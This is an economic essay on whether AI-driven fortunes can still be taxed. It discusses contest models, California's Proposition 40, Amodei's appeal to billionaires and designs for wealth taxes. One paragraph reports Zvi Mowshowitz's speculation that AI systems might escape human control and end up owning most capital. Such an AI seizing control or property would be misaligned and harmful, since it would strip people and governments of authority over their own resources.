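| Washington, 2024 | Fewer than 4,000 payers | Repeal initiative | Voters | Tax kept | Merits, helped by the ballot wording |
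| Colorado, 2026 | Incomes above about $511,000 | Campaign, rival measure and lawsuit | Voters | Passed | Merits, since most people's tax fell |
| California, 2026 | 250 people with $2.3 trillion | Campaign, rival measures and departures | Voters | Rejected | Money and merits, hard to separate |
| France, 2025–26 | 1,800 households above €100 million | Public warnings | Parliament | Rejected | Rules, since voters could not decide directly |
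| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–25 | Investors in a company worth $500 billion | Conditions on new investment | Directors and two attorneys general | Removed | Money |

The owners of the largest fortunes mostly avoided limits, including California's billionaires, France's richest families and OpenAI's investors. The taxes that succeeded in Washington and Colorado cost each payer far less. But Sweden's business owners had much smaller fortunes and did just as well. The larger fortunes also tended to face taxes on assets, which are harder to design and defend than taxes on income. People with no money at stake also disagreed about California's tax, and Hong (2026), in *San Francisco Democrats break with their party over the billionaire tax*, notes that Nancy Pelosi chose not to endorse it.

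Hardly any of these cases let us compare the same place before and after its fortunes grew. California comes closest. Boll and colleagues calculate that the real wealth of the state's billionaire class grew thirtyfold between 1982 and 2025, while average family income about doubled. In June 1982, more than 60 percent of voters abolished the state's inheritance and gift taxes. In 2026, 47 percent voted to take 5 percent of every billionaire's wealth. The comparison is rough because the older taxes also reached ordinary families, but it is some evidence against the idea that small fortunes are easy to tax.

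### A contest between supporters and opponents

A simple model helps show when growing fortunes should matter. Suppose supporters put effort *S* into passing a tax, opponents put effort *R* into stopping it, and the chance of passage is *S* ÷ (*S* + *R*). The economist Gordon Tullock modeled lobbying as this kind of contest in 1980.

If the two sides start equal, supporters have a 50 percent chance of winning. California billionaires' wealth grew by 144 percent from 2023 to 2025. If their effort grew as fast and supporters' effort stayed the same, supporters' chance would fall to 1 ÷ (1 + 2.44), or 29 percent. Measured from the end of 2021, when wealth was less depressed, the growth was about 70 percent, which would give supporters a 37 percent chance. If both sides' effort grows at the same rate, the chance stays at 50 percent.

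Political effort does not have to grow as fast as wealth, though. If it had since 1982, opponents' effort would have grown thirtyfold while supporters' doubled, and supporters' chance of winning would have fallen from 50 percent to about 6 percent. Yet Californians voted three times between 2012 and 2026 to raise or keep higher taxes on top incomes.

People have more reason to spend according to what they could gain or lose. Let supporters gain *A* if the tax passes and let opponents lose *B*. Each side keeps spending until one more dollar improves its expected result by exactly a dollar:

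- For supporters, this happens when *A* × *R* ÷ (*S* + *R*)² = 1.
- For opponents, it happens when *B* × *S* ÷ (*S* + *R*)² = 1.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *S* ÷ *R* = *A* ÷ *B*, so the chance of passage is *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*), which does not depend on the opponents' total wealth. If their fortunes double and the tax rate stays the same, they have twice as much to lose, but the tax also raises twice as much for everyone else. Croucher describes the same two effects when he predicts that every new AI fortune will enlarge both the prize and the resistance.

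The result changes if supporters cannot raise more money, however much they stand to gain. If *S* is fixed and opponents can choose how much to spend, the chance becomes the square root of *S* ÷ *B*.

| What happens when fortunes grow by 144 percent | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' effort grows as fast, supporters' stays the same | 50% | 29% |
| Both sides' effort grows equally | 50% | 50% |
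| Both sides choose their spending, at a fixed tax rate | 50% | 50% |
| Supporters have a fixed budget, opponents choose | 50% | 32% |

The fourth row is probably the closest to California, where one union supplied nearly all the money for the campaign in favour of the tax. The danger from growing fortunes therefore depends largely on how supporters pay for their campaigns. A tax should be less vulnerable to growing fortunes if it gives a well-funded organisation a direct stake.

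The model predicts far more spending than occurred. If each side had $100 billion at stake in Proposition 40, the model predicts that each would spend $25 billion. Opponents spent about 1.5 percent of that, and supporters about 0.1 percent. Free riding explains part of the gap, because nobody on either side had the whole $100 billion at stake. Campaign spending also has diminishing returns, since the fiftieth advertisement a voter sees has less effect than the first.

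The model also leaves out public opinion before the campaign. If a tax is so popular that each unit of its supporters' effort counts twice as much as a unit of its opponents', the chance starts at 67 percent and falls to 45 percent in the first scenario. The model also omits courts, governors and two-thirds majority requirements, which decided several of the cases in the table.

It also leaves out repeal. A tax that faces a 5 percent chance of repeal every year has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. If a legislature acts ten years early, with an even chance of success, there is a 30 percent chance that the tax will be in place when the fortunes arrive. That is about the same as the 29 percent chance from waiting, shown in the first row. The 5 percent is only an assumption, but it shows how a modest risk of repeal can cancel the advantage of acting early.

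### Why democracy may not be enough

The contest takes the political system as given. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) study what happens when a reform gives ordinary people more formal (*de jure*) power. An elite that expects to lose under the new rules has more reason to invest in informal (*de facto*) power, through lobbying, bribery or force.

In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite offsets the reform completely. Suppose the reform gives citizens an advantage worth ten units of influence, and the elite can buy influence at a constant price. Before the reform, the elite bought influence until one more unit was no longer worth the price. The reform doesn't change that calculation, so the elite buys ten more units and policy stays the same. Acemoglu and Robinson call one possible outcome a captured democracy, in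 which elections continue but economic policy favours the elite. Their historical examples include the American South after the Civil War, where landowners kept control of Black workers who had legally gained the vote.

California partly fits this account. The citizens' initiative gave the union a way around the legislature, and within three months of its proposal Brin and Schmidt had created a committee to fight it. But the offset is only partial if influence becomes more expensive as the elite buys more, or if no amount of money can persuade some voters. Washington's high earners offset little. Acemoglu signed the 2025 letter supporting the French tax, so he evidently does not think such taxes are hopeless.

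Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, shows in *Unequal Societies* (2000) how rising inequality can reduce support for redistribution even if no one buys influence. Economists often expect the opposite, because a typical voter gains more from taxing the top when inequality is higher. But some redistribution works like insurance, or like a loan for education that a bank would refuse to make. When incomes are fairly equal, most people can expect to benefit from it. As inequality grows, more well-off people expect to pay in more than they get out, and they often have more political influence than the poor.

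Less redistribution then leaves poorer families unable to pay for education, which keeps inequality high. Two similar countries can therefore settle into different patterns, one with low inequality and generous redistribution and the other with high inequality and little redistribution. An earlier version, Bénabou's *Unequal Societies* (1996), adds that temporary shocks can have permanent effects. *Inequality, Technology, and the Social Contract* (Bénabou, 2004) also examines how new technology can change which welfare systems last.

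If the AI boom is a shock of this kind, support for redistribution might shrink permanently in a country that waits too long. That would be a strong reason to act early, but it applies better to broad welfare programmes than to a billionaire tax. Only about 250 Californians would have owed Proposition 40's tax, so people who were merely well-off had little reason to fear having to pay it. France did not adopt a tax on the very rich even though 86 percent of people supported one.

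### Acting early, waiting and the chance of a backlash

The strongest evidence for acting early is how quickly the new fortunes appeared. Anthropic was worth $4.1 billion in the spring of 2023, according to Fortune (2026). Its seven co-founders hold nearly equal stakes, so they could not all have been billionaires then. Three and a half years later, each had about $20 billion. They would have had little immediate reason to fight a billionaire tax proposed in 2023.

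Existing taxes also have an advantage over proposed ones, because undecided voters tend to leave things as they are. The federal income tax started low in 1913 and rose steeply within a generation. Once a government has the legal power to tax something and officials who know how to do it, raising the rate is much easier than creating a new tax.

But in 2023 hardly anyone was demanding a tax on Anthropic's founders, and nobody could tell which AI start-ups would succeed. Reliable information about a company's value comes later than it used to. Semafor's *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse* points out that Google was worth $23 billion when it went public in 2004, so nearly all of its growth to $4 trillion happened while its shares had a public price. Today's AI companies have grown by hundreds of billions of dollars while still private and hard to value.

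Large fortunes can also provoke a backlash that makes them easier to tax. The federal income and estate taxes of 1913 and 1916 came after decades in which industrialists built large fortunes. Billionaires' wealth worldwide rose by 16 percent in 2025 to $18.3 trillion, according to Oxfam figures cited by Fortune. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) quotes Governor Newsom's warning that resentment of billionaires and automation would dominate the elections of 2026 and 2028. Tom Steyer, a rich former hedge fund manager, backed California's tax while running for governor.

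Public anger may not produce a tax on wealth, because politicians can respond with a proposal that has little chance of passing soon, such as a national tax that needs the approval of Congress. Newsom is an example. In *It's time for a national billionaires’ tax and a new social compact*, he describes the circularity problem almost exactly, writing that "Money buys influence, and influence rewrites the rules," but he also says he will vote against the tax on his own state's ballot.

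Jacobin argues from California's history that the loss of Proposition 40 was one defeat in a longer conflict. That is plausible, since the top income-tax rates also began as a temporary measure. Croucher proposes that the paradox would be refuted if a bigger tax on bigger fortunes passed anyway. But passing one such tax would disprove only the strongest version of the paradox, that the rich always win.

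### If AI makes capital nearly everything

All of this assumes that ordinary people keep some economic importance. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider what would happen if that assumption were false. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

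They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated equipment, the return on it fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income stayed between about 20 and 40 percent. But if robots can do all the work, adding more of them remains useful without more workers, and nearly all income goes to the robots' owners.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for American income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel expect that, without redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when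 full automation arrives, or to their heirs.

They don't quite argue for taxing early. They expect redistribution within a country to become easier as long as democracy survives, because the state will no longer need to reward hard work or entrepreneurship. But they expect international cooperation to get harder. If capital earns 5 percent a year, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the high-tax one. If it earns 100 percent, this takes no more than a year. A tax haven that attracted enough robots might also outgrow the countries trying to punish it. On their assumptions, an agreement between countries is urgent, but domestic tax rates can wait.

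Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects to jumping to the extreme case in which labour's share of income falls to zero. Capital's share could instead rise to 60 or 70 percent and stop there. Labour's share would reach zero only if people had no advantage in any task, or if the return on capital stayed high however much capital existed. Rapid progress makes the second condition less likely, because owners have to keep replacing equipment that has become obsolete.

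He also argues that taxing capital before automation is complete would hurt workers. If savers need a 4 percent return after tax and the state takes a third of the return, equipment has to earn 6 percent before tax. Companies then buy less of it, and their workers produce and earn less. This is a serious objection to taxing all capital during that period, but a weaker one to taxing a few hundred owners, because a company keeps its machines when its founder sells some shares. The Scandinavian study found that emigration did little harm to total investment, though that finding leaves out lower saving by those who stayed.

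Zvi Mowshowitz raises a more basic doubt in *Dos Capital*. He thinks that if AI could replace everyone, people might not keep control of their property or their governments, and AI systems might end up owning most of the capital. If democratic control survived, he would expect massive redistribution, including confiscation of the largest fortunes; otherwise, whoever had taken control would decide what happened to the wealth. On this view, passing a tax early matters much less than making sure elected governments can still enforce one later.

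Economists can also make a case for waiting. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch when the rest will breed. The best tax rate depends on how much people value the future. If AI capital grows by 20 percent a year and the public discounts future money at 5 percent, a dollar left untaxed for ten years is worth $3.80 today. Waiting is then better than taxing now if the government has at least a 26 percent chance of still being able to collect the tax in ten years.

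The circularity problem is the fear that this chance will fall. A state could avoid the choice by taking shares instead of cash and keeping them, since its holding would then grow as fast as the founders'. Korinek and Lockwood also assess sovereign wealth funds, state-owned investment funds that could hold such shares.

### Amodei's appeal to other billionaires

A tax would face much less opposition if rich owners supported it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked them to do so in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he worries that a few people could become so rich that they effectively control government policy, while ordinary citizens lose the influence that comes from being needed as workers. He thinks AI could produce personal fortunes "well into the trillions" of dollars.

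He calls for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He argues pragmatically that billionaires who refuse to support a good tax will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He names no rate or threshold, and he counts "poorly designed wealth taxes" among the proposals that would not solve the real problem. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* reports that, in a separate post, he suggested taxing AI companies or raising the capital gains tax to pay for a universal basic income. Neither would take much from a founder who keeps his shares, at least at first, because companies that only build AI models were still making heavy losses when his essay appeared (Fortune, 2026) and a capital gains tax applies only to sales.

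Amodei's appeal is more credible because he would probably owe a good deal under a tax on large fortunes. He also says that leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away their power as well as their wealth, but the special share described in Anthropic's filing leaves its founders with a majority of votes on most matters.

Amodei's argument to billionaires works only if a bad version of the tax might pass. In June 2026, California's union offered to settle for a 2 percent tax instead of 5 percent. A billionaire who cared only about the money should have preferred a certain 2 percent tax if he thought the 5 percent tax had more than a 40 percent chance of passing. That was a reasonable estimate because the measure was ahead in the polls, unless he expected a campaign to reduce its chances. Newsom rejected the offer, so nobody learned what the billionaires would have done. They spent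 their money on defeating the tax and banning future ones, and the ban has weakened the threat behind his appeal in California.

### Cheaper persuasion and lobbying

AI could also help the owners of these fortunes by making political campaigns cheaper or more effective. Two large studies from 2025 suggest that chatbots can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make its claims less accurate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues found that conversations with a chatbot moved opinion in Massachusetts on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

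Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but most voters in a real campaign have not. The contest model is another reason for caution. If AI halves the cost of persuasion for both sides, the chance of passage stays the same, even when supporters have a fixed budget. It changes only if one side has better tools or uses them more.

AI companies' founders might have such an advantage, though the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the 2026 midterms. A small union or charity could gain more from cheap research and drafting than a billionaire who already employs lobbyists. So could an understaffed tax office that has to check the value of a private company. There is little direct evidence for any of these effects yet. The growth of the fortunes is a better-established reason for concern.

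### Designs meant to survive opposition

**A threshold that nobody meets yet** should attract the least resistance, but someone may reach it very soon. In January 2026, Amodei put the world's largest fortune, Elon Musk's, at roughly $700 billion. By the time California's tax qualified for the ballot that summer, Newsom was writing about the first trillionaire. If a tax on fortunes above $1 trillion had been drafted in January as a precaution, someone would have reached the threshold before most legislatures could have passed it. A much higher threshold would have the same weakness as OpenAI's cap, because nobody would depend on the money.

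Exit taxes need to be in force before people leave. As in Norway, they do little to stop founders from leaving while their shares are still cheap, and announcing one in advance gives everyone else a reason to leave before it takes effect. The US federal government already has an exit tax, but a state that charged people for leaving would invite a legal challenge under the constitutional right to travel.

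**Payment in shares** addresses the complaint that founders have no cash. The investor Mark Cuban also made that complaint about Proposition 40, according to the Washington Examiner's *California’s wealth tax is already failing*. Taking shares early could also be very profitable for the state. In the spring of 2023, a 5 percent stake in Anthropic was worth $205 million. At the company's May 2026 valuation, it would have been worth $48 billion, before accounting for dilution from shares issued to later investors. Most start-ups fail, so a state would also collect many worthless stakes, but those would cost it little.

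State ownership carries a political risk, because a government that owns part of an AI company profits when the company does and may regulate it less strictly. Amodei already worries that the government's interests are too closely tied to the industry's. State ownership could therefore reduce the founders' wealth while giving the government a reason to protect their companies.

Dedicating a tax's revenue to specific beneficiaries works best once they are receiving the money. Voters in Washington and California kept taxes that were already raising money for public services, while Proposition 40, which could only promise money for health care, lost. A promise can be enough, as it was in Massachusetts in 2022, but supporters then have less to defend.

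This favours a small tax that funds something from its first year and that legislators can raise later, as Congress did with the income tax. But a small tax does little to limit power in the meantime. Schrager (2026) rejects the political case for these taxes altogether in *Taxing the Wealthy Won’t Reduce Their Power*. At a rate of 1 percent she is close to right, because the largest fortunes would grow much faster than the tax reduced them. Legislators who tried to raise the rate later would also face owners with larger fortunes, which early action was meant to prevent.

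**International minimum taxes** would weaken the threat to relocate, but they need the cooperation of the countries that gain most from staying out. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15 percent minimum tax for large companies. In January 2026, the United States government weakened that tax on behalf of its companies by getting the other countries to agree, under pressure, to exempt American multinationals from two of the tax's main rules. A minimum tax on individuals could work with fewer countries if each also kept taxing its emigrants for some years after they left, as Sweden could.

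Limiting political money first would make the later contest over the tax fairer, but in the United States it is probably harder than passing the tax, because of the Supreme Court's rulings on ballot campaigns. France already has strict limits on political donations, and its parliament still rejected the Zucman tax. Spending limits may help where voters decide directly, but they don't give the tax's supporters a majority in parliament.

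### Owners who act first

Founders can also act early. They usually know how promising their company is before any tax office does, and most of what they need to do requires only a lawyer. Jensen Huang put shares into trusts in 2012 and 2016, years before Nvidia became one of the world's most valuable companies. A tax passed in 2026 that counted only what a person legally owned would miss many of those shares.

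Billionaires can also avoid a wealth tax by leaving before its cutoff date. According to *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax* (Munis, 2026), the six who had publicly left the state before the cutoff reduced the tax's potential revenue by $27 billion. That was about a quarter of what the tax's supporters first hoped for, though the six were less than 3 percent of the state's billionaires.

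Opponents can also change the law in advance. Texas banned wealth taxes when none had a realistic chance of passing there, and California's new ban covers taxes that no one has yet proposed. Few people will fight a measure that does not affect them yet, which helps these bans pass just as supporters of an early tax hope it will help theirs. The bans are also harder to undo than an ordinary tax law. A legislature that wants to act before the fortunes grow may find that their owners have already secured a ban.
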